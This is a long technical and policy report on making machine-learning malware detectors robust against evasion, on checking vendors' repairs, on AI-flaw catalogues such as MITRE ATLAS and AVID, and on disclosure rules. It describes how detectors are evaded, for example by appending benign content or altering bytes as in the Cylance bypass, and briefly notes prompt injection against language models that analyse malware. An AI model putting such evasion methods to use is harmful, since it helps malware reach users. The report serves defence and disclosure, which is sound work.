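Training on altered files gave Magika, Google's file-type model, only narrow protection. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* reports that training with up to 10 altered bytes per file lowered Magika's accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and raising the limit to 15 lowered it to below 90%. In both cases, attacks that changed more bytes than the limit almost always succeeded, and the researchers abandoned this defence.

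Protection may not carry over between methods of attack either. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) describes detectors trained to resist MalGuise, an attack that searches through possible changes. An attack that calculates its changes from the model's gradients still bypassed them 100% of the time. Training against the gradient attack did not consistently help against MalGuise. McFadden and colleagues had a better result with Android detectors. Adversarial training lowered the detectors' initial performance but made them more robust to an attacker they had not faced in training. The researchers credit the diversity of their modified samples. That diversity may explain why the two studies' results differ, although the studies also used different detectors and attacks.

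Retraining also gives attackers a chance to poison the training data, as in the experiment in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*. A vendor that retrains on reported bypasses therefore has to be sure those samples are labelled correctly.

### Models whose score added content cannot lower

A monotone model blocks this kind of bypass because adding a feature to a file can never lower its score. In a linear model, features an attacker can add therefore cannot have negative weights. The malicious file in the example then scores −1 + 3 + 2 = 4, and appending content to it cannot lower that score.

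The monotone model can also flag legitimate software. A legitimate remote-administration tool with the same two suspicious features and the same two signs of harmlessness scored −0.5 under the original model, which let it through. The monotone model gives it 4, the same score as the malware, so no threshold can separate the two, and the vendor has to accept the false alarm or miss the malware.

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, proved that a detector is robust if no change available to the attacker can lower any feature's value and the model is monotone, meaning that its score never falls when a feature's value rises. A modified file then scores at least as high as the original, so a file that scored above the detection threshold still does after the change.

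The condition on features often fails. An attacker may be unable to remove a program's readable strings but can add new ones, which reduces the proportion of any particular character. EMBER's features include such proportions, so an attacker can lower a monotone model's score by adding strings.

Gimenez and colleagues compared several remedies on decision-tree models using EMBER's features. They ran eight attacks on 200 malicious files that the model had caught. The table also gives the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a model scores a random malicious file above a random harmless one.

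| Version of the model | Area under the ROC curve | Files still caught after all eight attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Monotone | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| Easily lowered features removed | 93.8% | 100% |
| Monotone, with those features removed | 86.7% | 100% |
| Adversarial training | 97.6% | About 95% |

Making the model monotone without changing its features reduced accuracy with no benefit. Removing the features that the attacks could lower, a more systematic version of what Cylance did, stopped every attack. However, each attack had only 60 seconds per file, and the researchers chose which features to remove by studying 1,033 examples of modified malware. A new kind of change might lower a feature they had kept. Adversarial training seems to offer the best trade-off in the table, but it is also the remedy most likely to fail against an unfamiliar attack.

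Monotone models suit Android detectors better, because attackers mostly add features to an app rather than remove them. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) trained detectors on Google Play apps from 2021 and tested them on apps from July 2022 to December 2024. Attackers could add up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps to each malicious one. None of the five attacks got malware past a fully monotone detector. The strongest attack bypassed all but one of the ordinary detectors from earlier research at least 95% of the time.

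Herzog and colleagues measured the drop in F1, a score that combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

| Detector | F1, ordinary version | F1, monotone version | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalSets, the researchers' own design | 48.1 | 38.4 | 20% |
| Drebin, a linear model | 30.5 | 23.6 | 23% |
| Decision trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 37% |
| DeepDrebin, a neural network | 37.5 | 13.1 | 65% |

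MalSets loses the least, partly because it keeps only the strongest value in the app for each kind of signal instead of adding the values up, so harmless features can't cancel a suspicious one. It also uses features that never appeared in its training data, which helps it tell apart apps that would otherwise look alike.

A partial repair can be worse than no repair. When the researchers constrained only the last layer of DeepDrebin, its F1 fell by 20 points and the strongest attack still succeeded every time.

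Whether the monotone version of MalSets is worth its lower performance without attacks depends on how common attacks are. Without them, the ordinary version scored almost 10 points higher. When the attacker modified every malicious app and the detectors kept retraining on the results, the ordinary version fell to 36.7, or to 30.3 against a more persistent attacker, while the monotone version stayed at 38.4. A vendor would need to know how much of the malware its customers encounter has been modified in this way. Monotone models also don't prevent poisoning, or stop an attacker who can remove suspicious features without breaking the malware.

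In an older test, reported in *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019), monotone classifiers flagged an average of just under 2% of harmless PDFs, compared with 0.07% for an ordinary neural network. On 10,000 harmless files, that is nearly 200 false alarms instead of 7.

### Certified robustness

Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee about a particular file. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (Gibert, 2024) presents a method that guarantees that no block of added content up to a given size can make that file evade the detector.

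The detector splits the file into chunks, classifies each one separately and takes a majority vote. If 10 of 12 chunks look malicious, an attacker who overwrites three of them can at most reduce the vote to 7 malicious against 5 harmless, so the verdict holds. But an attacker who appends nine harmless chunks changes it to 10 against 11. The guarantee therefore holds only up to a certain file size, and malware authors have little reason to keep their files small. Another method, randomized smoothing, classifies many copies of the file, each with random bytes deleted or masked, and also takes a majority vote.

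Similar-looking defences may offer different assurances. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) points out that one chunk-based defence provides a formal guarantee against overwritten and appended content, while another is supported only by test results.

Certification performed poorly in a broad comparison. In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) trained 30 Windows detectors on the same data and attacked them with changes ranging from small edits to megabytes of inserted content. They scored each detector from 0 to 1 on how well its detection held up. A neural network called BBDnn scored 0.79 without certification, but 0.58 with one form of chunk voting and 0.61 with random deletions. The certified versions scored lower even though their test was easier, since they faced only attacks designed against other models. Certification helped some weaker networks, raising one from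 0.01 to 0.19. These results are consistent with the guarantees, which cover only changes up to a set size.

Random deletions also slow the detector down. Judging from the benchmark's speed scores, BBDnn took about 0.02 seconds per file on an ordinary processor without them and about three seconds with them. The best detector overall was an uncertified decision-tree model that used EMBER's features.

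### Layers around the model

A vendor can also leave the model unchanged and rely on other layers of detection, as CERT/CC advised. In *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (2026), Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues measured how much such layers help. They combined 236 public signatures, a decision-tree model and a neural network that reads a program's behaviour in an emulator. They then added content to 700 malicious files to get them past the system.

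In the most robust version, signatures stopped about 75% of the attacks when the attacker didn't know them, but only about 25% when the attacker could avoid triggering them. Vendors often store signatures on customers' computers, where an attacker can extract them, so the lower figure may be more realistic.

That version also took at least four seconds per file on average, about ten times as long as the others. The faster versions skipped the emulator whenever the decision-tree model was confident. In the version that was fastest to train, an attacker could often defeat the whole system by fooling that model alone, and the behaviour layer stopped almost nothing that got past the first two layers. Ponte and colleagues did not attack the behaviour layer directly, so the protection may be even weaker than they measured.

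### Checking a repair

A tester can begin with the samples from the original report. If the detector still misses them, the repair has failed. If it catches them, the vendor may have fixed the model or only added signatures for those exact files.

New variants are a better test if the tester searches for them again using the updated detector. In *Mal-D2GAN* (2025), researchers retrained a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, until it caught 100% of the modified samples. They then retrained the program that had generated those samples, and the detector caught only 0.29% of the new ones. With two other generators, it caught 17% and 100% of the new samples. A tester who used only the last generator would have concluded that the repair was complete. For Cylance, this test would mean searching for other text that makes the updated model classify malware as safe, not just trying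 the game's text on more malware.

A tester also has to measure false positives, because a vendor can stop a bypass by lowering the threshold. In the linear example, a threshold of −0.6 would catch the modified malware at −0.5, but it would also flag the remote-administration tool. Measuring a change in the false-positive rate takes many harmless files. At a rate of 0.1%, a test on 1,000 files produces one false alarm on average, too few to show whether the rate has doubled. A test on 100,000 files would produce about 100.

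EXE-Bench suggests how to combine these checks. Ponte and colleagues set each detector to a 1% false-positive rate where possible, strengthened the attacks step by step, and retested the detectors on later files. Testing on later files matters for a repair too, since even the best model's F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.78 on them.

A repair that passes its check can still be undone the next time the model is retrained. Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, call this security regression. They measure it as the share of test files that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. Suppose the old model catches 900 of 1,000 malicious files, and the new one catches 60 that the old one missed but misses 40 that the old one caught. The new model catches more files in total, 920, but its security regression is 4%.

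An updated detector can miss malware that the previous version caught. In one set of experiments, up to 3–6% of malware regressed in this way after updates. Penalising the new model during training for departing from the old one's correct answers reduced the problem by up to half. Updates can also weaken robustness to particular attacks, even when the new model is more robust on average. In tests on image classifiers, *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) found that roughly 2% to 6% of attacks that had failed against the old model succeeded against its replacement. A vendor should therefore keep the samples from every reported bypass and run them again after each retraining, as software developers do with old bugs.

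### Updates that leave no version to test

Outsiders can't easily make these checks when the vendor changes a model in its own cloud. Cylance updated its cloud scoring first, and CERT/CC wrote that customers' computers "should have silently applied the patch" once they connected to Cylance's services. This protected most customers without any action by their IT departments, which helped because the bypass was already in the news.

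A researcher can keep an old copy of installed software to compare with the new one, but can't do this with a cloud model. If the cloud model's verdict on a file changes, the vendor might have retrained the model, moved the threshold or blocked that one file. The result also applies only to the model as it was when tested, because the vendor can replace it at any time without announcing it. As the Proofpoint case showed, version fields in CVE records don't capture such changes well.

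Google's repair of Magika raises a harder problem because it depends on secrecy. Gmail had been using the model Google had published, so an attacker could study the public copy. Changing 13 bytes fooled the model in 90% of cases. The production version now scrambles each file's bytes with lightweight encryption and a secret key before classifying them. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, even an attacker who trained 512 substitute models would need to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file.

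Those figures come from researchers at Google and Google DeepMind, who acknowledge that an attacker with full access to the production model could still succeed. Outsiders can send files through Gmail and see what arrives, but they can't repeat the measurements on the model itself. Google could make that possible by publishing the repaired model and its key, but attackers would then again have an exact copy to study.

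## Other catalogues that record failures of learned detectors

Anyone checking a repair needs a record of the original bypass, and the CVE catalogue often has none. MITRE ATLAS, the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) and the AI Incident Database, which cover AI failures in general, include some of the missing cases. Customers consulting them would want to know which product and version a flaw affects, whether the vendor has fixed it, how severe it is and how someone tested it. Ideally, customers' security tools would also receive each entry automatically.

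### MITRE ATLAS

ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) is a public catalogue of attacks on AI. MITRE, the non-profit that runs CVE, maintains it and lists techniques separately from case studies. A technique (identifier beginning AML.T) is a general method, such as training a stand-in for the target's model. A case study (identifier beginning AML.CS) describes one attack as a series of steps, each linked to a technique. Techniques therefore resemble CWE's weakness types, while case studies are closer to CVE records.

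Since September 2025, each technique has also had a maturity level of "feasible" (it has worked in research), "demonstrated" or "realized" (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025). These levels rate the evidence for a technique in general, so they don't measure how badly a bypass affects a particular product.

MITRE (2026) listed 68 case studies in its July release, up from 33 in September 2025. Eight of the 68 concern systems that detect malware, spam or phishing, or the data used to train such systems.

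| Case study | Target | Recorded result | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| AML.CS0000 | Palo Alto Networks' detector of malware's network traffic | Altered traffic rated harmless with over 80% confidence | Exercise |
| AML.CS0001 | Palo Alto Networks' detector of domain names generated by botnets | Detection of 16 botnet families fell from over 70% to under 25% | Exercise |
| AML.CS0002 | VirusTotal | Vendors labelled files as ransomware, though most would not run | Incident |
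| AML.CS0003 | Two Cylance products | Added text got malware past the detector | Exercise |
| AML.CS0008 | Proofpoint Email Protection | Emails written with the help of a copied model got through | Exercise |
| AML.CS0014 | Kaspersky's cloud malware model | Most modified files evaded it | Exercise |
| AML.CS0032 | A commercial detector of phishing pages | Altered logos fooled one model, but other components caught the pages | Incident |
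| AML.CS0043 | Language models that analyse malware | Prompt injection failed on the models tested | Incident |

Five of the eight were exercises by researchers. The other three were real incidents, but there is no proof that an attacker got a malicious file or page past a complete product in any of them. In the VirusTotal incident, someone submitted many altered copies of one ransomware program, which led several vendors to flag files that mostly didn't work.

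The strength of the evidence varies between exercises. In AML.CS0000, Palo Alto's researchers trained their own model to resemble the production model, and the entry does not make clear which of the two they finally evaded. AML.CS0001 describes a method that evades "most" learned detectors of botnet domains, but its figures come from a single publicly available model.

Learned detectors are also becoming a smaller part of the catalogue. Of the 35 case studies added since September 2025, only AML.CS0043 concerns malware detection. Most of the others involve language models and agents built on them.

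A case study has fields for the target, the date, the people responsible and the references, but none for the affected version, the fix or the severity. MITRE sometimes puts such details in the description. AML.CS0067, on a flaw in Anthropic's Claude Code, gives the version that fixed it and the date. AML.CS0036 records how three companies responded to the same report. None of the eight detector entries includes a fixed version or a vendor's response.

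### Cylance and Proofpoint in ATLAS

MITRE describes the Cylance case in six steps. The researchers read Cylance's public talks and patent filings, obtained the product, and turned on detailed logging, which exposed how the product scored files. They then worked out which features raised or lowered the score, added features of harmless files to malware, and evaded the detector.

The logging step is useful to other vendors, who can check whether their own logs reveal as much. MITRE links this step to the same technique, AML.T0063, as the scores that Proofpoint left in email headers, so readers can see that both attacks began with a product revealing its model's output. The CVE catalogue can't show this connection because it has no record for Cylance, and its Proofpoint record lists an uninformative weakness type.

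The ATLAS entry on the Cylance bypass gives the wrong cause. It attributes the bypass to a second model that overrode the main network, but the text Skylight added changed the main network's own score. A developer who relied on the entry might remove a similar override and leave the network's error in place.

The entry's date, 7 September 2019, is also misleading. Skylight presented the remaining details at a conference that day, but the bypass had been public since July. MITRE revised the entry in March 2026, but it still doesn't mention Cylance's patch or link to CERT/CC's note.

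The Proofpoint entry has better references, including the CVE record and the researchers' code. However, it states that the product labels an email as spam when its overall score is too low. Proofpoint disputed that the exposed score worked this way, but ATLAS doesn't link to its reply, so a reader has to find it through the CVE record.

### The AI Vulnerability Database

AVID is a project of the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a US non-profit. Its records are either vulnerabilities, which describe recurring failures, or reports, which document single occurrences with evidence. Identifiers contain a V for vulnerabilities or an R for reports, so the Cylance bypass, AVID-2023-V004, is catalogued as a vulnerability. AVID launched with 13 vulnerabilities and five reports, and at the time compared its vulnerabilities to CVE records.

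In March 2026, AVID's *Database* listed 40 vulnerabilities, and its highest report number was AVID-2026-R0709. Six of the vulnerabilities concern security products or malware data, and all six match case studies in ATLAS.

AVID had intended to cover more than ATLAS, including unintentional failures and the details others would need to reproduce a result. Its Cylance entry lacks those details. The entry repeats ATLAS's one-sentence summary and links to Skylight's post, but omits the version, the severity and the fix. It also lists the two Cylance products as the "deployer" and leaves the developer blank, so a search by developer would miss it.

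AVID's taxonomy classifies a failure by its effect and by its stage in the development lifecycle. According to OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, the effect view helps auditors assess risks, which AVID groups under security, ethics and performance. The lifecycle view helps developers find the stage a failure belongs to. The Cylance and Proofpoint entries have identical codes, for an adversarial example at the deployment stage, so the codes don't show that only one of the attacks involved copying a model.

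AVID is still active but no longer focuses on products like these. Majumdar announced in *What's New in AVID* that, with its 2026 relaunch, it would cover only general-purpose AI, such as language models and the tools and applications built around them. The relaunch added 277 reports. AVID has paused adding vulnerability records because AI security practitioners have not agreed on what an AI vulnerability is. It keeps the older entries but marks them as belonging to its earlier, broader scope.

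The new scope leads to some odd results. AVID has four reports on picklescan, the tool with a blocklist of dangerous functions, presumably because developers of general-purpose AI use it to check saved models. A new bypass of a malware detector like Cylance's would fall outside the scope, though a bypass of a malware-analysis tool built on a language model would probably qualify.

This is a pity, because AVID's reports would suit detector bypasses well. One kind, called a measurement, contains a numerical result and the data behind it. A researcher could use it to record a bypass rate, which a CVSS score does not include. Many of AVID's 2026 measurements instead come from garak, a program that automatically tests language models for weaknesses.

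### Why incident databases seldom record a missed detection

The AI Incident Database collects published accounts of harm. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) define an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. The database doesn't decide whether each allegation is true.

A bypass found by researchers may have harmed nobody. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) wrote that reports of such unrealised risks had built up in the database's review queue, and compared these risks to vulnerabilities in computer security. The database's editors call them "issues", meaning alleged harms that have yet to occur or be detected.

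The database does include the Cylance bypass, with at least three accounts of it: Skylight's post, the Vice article and BlackBerry's (2019) statement confirming the problem. All three were easy to find because Skylight had taken its findings to the press.

A quiet failure is much less likely to appear in these catalogues. First, someone has to discover the malware that the detector missed. An investigator then has to establish that the model examined the file and misjudged it, and that the customer hadn't simply excluded the folder or switched off a feature. Finally, someone has to publish the finding, and neither the vendor nor the victim has much reason to.

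The phishing case in ATLAS shows how much a catalogue depends on someone first noticing the failure. Norton's researchers found phishing pages with altered logos in the logs of a commercial detection system. The model that detects brand imitation had missed the pages, but other components had flagged them. If every component had missed them, they would have looked like harmless pages in the logs.

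A broader definition of an incident wouldn't solve this problem, because somebody would still have to notice that the detector had failed. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts both harmful events and near misses, though it notes that no definition had gained general agreement by July 2025. Under its definition, malware that gets past a detector would be a harmful event if it does damage and a near miss if another layer stops it.

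The number of detector failures in an incident database mostly reflects how often researchers publicise them, so it is a poor guide to how often they happen.

### Numbers from outside the CVE Program

Other catalogues can number a flaw that has no CVE identifier. For example, the Cylance bypass has one number from CERT/CC and another in Russia's national vulnerability database.

The Global CVE Allocation System (GCVE), which Luxembourg's CIRCL started in 2025, makes this possible on a larger scale. Organisations that join can issue GCVE identifiers under their own policies, without the CVE Program's approval. GCVE reserves a prefix for existing CVE records, so one database can hold both.

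A GCVE numbering authority could therefore assign an identifier to a detector bypass even if a CNA had refused to because of rule 4.1.6, giving researchers and customers a common name for it. But two authorities could assign the same bypass different identifiers, or disagree about whether it should have one, and an identifier would help only customers whose tools recognise it. Neither ATLAS nor AVID gives a GCVE identifier for the Cylance bypass.

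### What a Cylance customer could have learned

The CVE catalogue and the NVD had nothing to offer a Cylance customer. The other registers had some of the answers.

| Register | Product and version | Fix | CVSS score | Test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Cylance products from before 21 July 2019 | Patch issued, but perhaps incomplete | 0, with no values filled in | Success rates of about 85% and 50% |
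| ATLAS | Two products, no version | Not mentioned | None | Link to Skylight's post |
| AVID | Two products, no version | Not mentioned | None | Link to Skylight's post |
| AI Incident Database | CylancePROTECT | BlackBerry's early statement, which promised a hotfix | None | Skylight's summary, with 100% of ten programs and close to 90% of 384 |

CERT/CC's note was by far the most useful, because only CERT/CC confirmed that Cylance had issued a patch and warned that it might be incomplete. CERT/CC also published the note two weeks after the bypass became public, early enough to help. ATLAS added its entry in December 2020 and AVID in March 2023, by which time the entries were useful mainly for research.

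Only BD's bulletin to its own customers gave the number of the corrected version. None of the four did, and neither did the Russian record from Positive Technologies.

A vulnerability scanner could not use any register in the table to identify affected computers. ATLAS data is available in STIX, a standard format that threat-intelligence platforms can import, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. An analyst can use the data to label an attack with the matching technique. But a technique applies to many products, so the label doesn't help anyone find an outdated copy of CylancePROTECT.

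ATLAS may become more useful for testing, because MITRE (2026) plans to release code for rehearsing attacks and to connect it to Caldera, its attack-simulation software. The initial scenarios involve prompt injection against organisations' chatbots, so customers of malware detectors may have to wait for relevant ones. AVID's software can import ATLAS case studies and NVD entries, as Majumdar describes, but if the source left out a version number, the imported entry will lack it too.

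Even a flaw with a CVE number can be missing from scan results. ATLAS case study AML.CS0023 concerns Ray, a program for running AI workloads across many computers. Ray's maker disputed a CVE record about the lack of a login check, which it regarded as a design decision. Researchers at the security company Oligo found that static scans did not show the flaw because the record was disputed, and that attackers had been exploiting exposed systems for at least seven months. If a vendor disputed the CVE record for a detector bypass, its customers' scanners might omit the bypass too.

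## How disclosure practice could be adapted

The catalogues often lack details that the researcher or vendor knew from the start, such as the affected version or the bypass rate. Several groups have proposed better ways to report AI flaws, notify vendors and decide what counts as a flaw. Most of these proposals are mainly for chatbots and other general-purpose AI, so they need some adjustment for learned detectors.

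### A common form for reports

FLARE-AI is an open-source online form for reporting flaws in AI systems, released as a demo on 1 July 2026. Before building it, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (*FLARE-AI*, 2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. The existing forms had 7 to 53 fields. Only CERT/CC's and Google's had a field for whether the reporter had already made the flaw public, although the people who receive reports consider this critical for deciding what to handle first. A researcher whose finding affected several companies often had to fill in a different form for each.

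Someone using FLARE-AI to report a flaw first states whether it has already caused harm and whether a malicious person could exploit it. (A third question diverts reports involving child sexual abuse material to the proper authorities.) The answers determine the type of report and the later questions. A detector bypass found by researchers has harmed nobody yet, but an attacker could use it, so it would presumably be filed as a vulnerability report. The form has up to 30 fields, six of which are required.

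FLARE-AI then produces a machine-readable file and suggests recipients based on the product named. These can include the developer, coordinators such as CERT/CC, and incident databases. The reporter chooses who receives the file, or downloads it and sends it independently. FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally, since a collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) note in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that only a few organisations receive reports through it so far.

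A detector bypass fits FLARE-AI's definition of a flaw, which closely resembles CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability and includes violations of an implicit security policy. FLARE-AI's system for routing reports suits a bypass less well, because the developers consulted were companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta, and none was mainly an antivirus vendor. Someone reporting a bypass of an antivirus product might have to find the vendor's address themselves or send the report to CERT/CC.

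The form also needs more detail about the product. AI developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version and how the reporter accessed the model, for example through a website or another company's product. A detector vendor would similarly need the software version, the date of the model, whether the device or the cloud service classified the file, and which other layers were active.

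The form has no obvious place for a bypass rate. Longpre and colleagues' sample report, about researchers who copied part of an OpenAI model, has a labelled field for the attacker's access but gives the copy's accuracy only in the written description. A bypass rate entered that way would be clear to a person, but a program couldn't easily sort reports by it. The optional statistical measures that the format allows would be a better place for the rate.

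Security researchers who tried early versions warned that near-identical reports could flood the system. This risk is serious for learned detectors because one automated tool can produce thousands of modified files. A vendor would do better to treat each method as one report, with the files attached as evidence.

### Notifying many vendors

CERT/CC's *CVD in a Nutshell* lists who else needs to know what, and when, as one of the core questions of coordinated disclosure. The process continues until nobody else needs to know anything. That point is hard to identify when a method that works on one detector might work on dozens of others.

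FLARE-AI can pass reports to VINCE, the platform on which CERT/CC, part of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute (SEI), coordinates disclosures. SEI staff then review the reports and, if necessary, contact other affected companies. Lauren McIlvenny of the SEI, who advised the project, says in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* that someone who finds a flaw in one system usually isn't checking whether other vendors share it. She adds that CERT/CC can issue CVE identifiers and vulnerability notes for flaws reported this way. CERT/CC would still have to apply the CVE rules on imperfect detection.

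In 2024, the SEI published a white paper on lessons from coordinating AI disclosures. Longpre and colleagues cite it as evidence that coordinators have begun to include AI flaws in their existing work, but find that people who report AI flaws still make little use of coordinators.

Detector vendors are easier to find than the users of gradient descent, whom CERT/CC did not try to list in 2020. But notifying more vendors makes a leak more likely. If each vendor independently had a 2% chance of leaking the details before publication, the chance of at least one leak would be about 13% with seven vendors and 44% with 29, the number CERT/CC notified about the 2026 ZIP problem.

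A coordinator could reduce this risk by giving vendors different amounts of detail. The vendor whose product the researcher bypassed would get the samples and a full account of the method. The others would get a description of the method and instructions for testing their own products, and would get the samples only if they also worked on those products. After the Cylance bypass, for example, other vendors could have learned how Skylight identified the features that most strongly led Cylance's model to rate a file as safe, and wouldn't have needed the text from the game.

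### Agreeing in advance on what counts as a flaw

Vendors and researchers often disagree about whether a bypass is a vulnerability or a detection gap. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposes settling more of these disagreements before anyone files a report. Each vendor would publish a model card, a document stating what its system is for (the intent) and which known problems the vendor does not plan to fix (the scope). A flaw would then be any unexpected behaviour outside the stated intent and scope.

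Several of their examples concern malware detectors. A vendor might state that its model classifies Windows programs as malicious or benign, with a false-positive rate of 0.001 and a false-negative rate of 0.1 for any customer with more than 100 devices. The vendor might also state that it does not plan to address packing, which is compressing a program to disguise it.

An average rate like this can hide a serious bypass. Suppose a customer receives 1,000 ordinary malicious files and the detector misses 60. An attacker then sends 50 modified files, and the detector misses 42. The bypass works 84% of the time, but the detector has missed 102 of 1,050 files, or 9.7%, which is within the stated 10%. A useful card would need a separate commitment for modified files. For example, it could commit that adding harmless content will change the verdict on no more than 5% of the malware the detector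 caught before modification.

Cattell and colleagues see little use in a report that a spam filter missed one email, and they think even thousands of misses may require only new training data. They consider a report valuable when it describes an easy way to get around the filter.

Under their process, a researcher submits samples, the model's outputs, and an explanation of how these contradict the card. The vendor can reject the report because the samples don't support it, the problem is out of scope, or the samples are unrepresentative. The last objection would matter for bypasses such as Skylight's, which had a higher success rate on a short list of common malware than on a larger set.

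Cattell and colleagues propose that a researcher whose report the vendor rejects could appeal to an independent panel, which could examine confidential data from the vendor. They also propose keeping the samples from every accepted report and retesting them periodically, which would help catch repairs that a later model undoes.

The main weakness is that vendors write their own cards. A vendor could exclude packing, which would rule out a large class of practical bypasses, or even exclude all deliberately modified files. But customers could read the exclusion before buying the product, whereas many now learn of such limits only from a bug bounty policy, if at all.

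A trial at the DEF CON conference in 2024 applied the process to a language model. Longpre and colleagues think it showed that structured outside testing can work on a large scale. A trial with a malware detector would be harder to run because participants would have to handle working malware safely.

### Including models in existing policies

Dempsey and Grotto (2021) argue in *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems* that existing disclosure policies should explicitly cover AI, including training data, algorithms and models. They oppose building a separate system for AI. They are unsure whether CVE and CVSS could be adapted to AI flaws, but see no reason to delay disclosure until that is settled.

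A detector vendor could accept reports of repeatable bypasses through its security team, even if it still sent reports of individual missed files to customer support. This is perhaps the easiest proposal for a vendor to adopt, and it wouldn't require promising a CVE identifier.

Most of the recommendations are for US agencies. Dempsey and Grotto wanted the Department of Homeland Security to confirm that its rule requiring federal agencies to have disclosure policies also covered AI systems. They also suggested that the government fund research into managing AI vulnerabilities that have no CVE number.

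Dempsey and Grotto also recommend that a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components, include any pre-trained models. If a detector vendor listed its current model and updated the list with each release, customers could check whether they had the version named in an advisory. The list would be less useful for a cloud model that changes several times a day.

They also suggest that an organisation may sometimes have to withdraw a vulnerable model until it can trust the model's security. This is seldom good advice for a malware detector, because a detector with a known bypass still catches most unmodified malware. Adding another layer of defence would usually be safer than switching the detector off.

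### When to publish

Dempsey and Grotto point out that the usual delay before publication assumes a fix is possible. An AI developer may be unable to repair a flaw, or even reduce its effects, however long the researcher waits.

An embargo is easiest to justify in the first days, because a vendor can often block the reported samples quickly even if a full repair takes much longer. With private notice, Cylance could have made its quick change to cloud scoring before attackers knew a bypass existed. Publishing a ready-made bypass also helps unskilled attackers most, since they couldn't have found it themselves.

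Early publication is easier to defend when customers can protect themselves. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends in *Securing AI* that disclosures do more to inform users and security managers, because vendors may be unable to secure their systems fully. A company that learns its antivirus product is easy to bypass can add a different product on its email server or restrict which programs employees may run. While the flaw is secret, the company doesn't know it needs these protections, and attackers may already be exploiting the flaw.

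Whether to publish a bypass before the vendor repairs the detector depends on how much publication would increase attacks and what share of them customers could then stop. Suppose attackers who found the bypass on their own use it twice a day, and publishing full details would raise that to ten. Customers who know about the bypass can stop a share *m* of the attacks. Until the repair, an embargo allows two successful attacks a day and publication allows 10 × (1 − *m*). Publication therefore leads to fewer successful attacks only if *m* is above 80%.

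Even without a complete fix, publishing may help attackers more than customers. But the number of attacks will probably rise above two a day as more attackers find the bypass, so the case for secrecy weakens over time. For a real product, a researcher would have to guess all these numbers, and the vendor and its customers might reasonably guess differently.

As a compromise, researchers could publish the type of flaw, the affected product and the bypass rate, but give the samples only to vendors. If this raised attacks to four a day instead of ten, publication would be better once customers could stop more than half of them. Skylight similarly withheld the game's name, but it gave Cylance no notice before publishing.

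Partial publication has two drawbacks. A skilled attacker may be able to exploit a flaw knowing only its type, given how quickly Skylight found its bypass. Customers also can't check the claim without samples, and CSET considers demonstrations especially important for machine learning because it is hard to tell whether a particular system is vulnerable without trying the attack. Sharing the samples with an independent testing company would partly solve the second problem, and customers would not have to rely on the vendor's assurance that the flaw was fixed.

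CSET also describes attacks on machine learning as brittle and often unsuccessful, so it sees them more as useful warnings than as real threats. That is not a safe assumption for malware detectors, because the attack by Yang and colleagues worked well against antivirus products' file scanning.

For a bypass like Cylance's, a reasonable schedule would begin with private notice to the vendor and a short embargo while it blocks the reported samples. The researcher would then publish the type of flaw and the measured bypass rates by CERT/CC's usual 45-day deadline, even if the vendor was still retraining the model. Signs that attackers were already using the bypass would justify publishing sooner.

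### What the law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software and connected devices sold in the EU. Cattell and colleagues note that it requires software makers to have a coordinated disclosure process. That duty applies from December 2027, but manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities from 11 September 2026. The reporting duty also covers products already on the market.

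The Act clearly covers antivirus software, since its list of "important" products includes software that searches for, removes or quarantines malicious software. It also covers a manufacturer's remote processing if the product needs it to perform one of its functions. The Act would therefore normally cover a cloud model that classifies files for an installed antivirus program, but it might not cover an email filter sold purely as an online service.

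A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product has 24 hours to send an early warning to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and to a national incident-response team. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available. The manufacturer must also inform affected users.

It is less clear whether a bypass used in an attack triggers these duties. The Act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" in a product that a cyber threat can exploit. This definition is broad enough to include a detector that accepts malware because of added text, and unlike the CVE rules, it has no exception for imperfect detection. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission.

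A vendor could object that the bypass didn't cause the breach, because the malware did the damage and the detector failed to stop it. The Act's preamble gives this objection some support, since it describes active exploitation as a breach that results from someone using a flaw in the product. The vendor could add that reporting every missed file within 24 hours would be impossible and would overwhelm the authorities.

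The second point is convincing for ordinary misses but much less so for a repeatable method aimed at a particular product. If a vendor confirmed that attackers had used such a method to get malware onto a customer's computer, the duty to report would probably apply. Calling the problem a detection gap would not by itself exempt the vendor, because the Act's definition doesn't depend on the vendor's label. A regulator or court could still take the narrower view.

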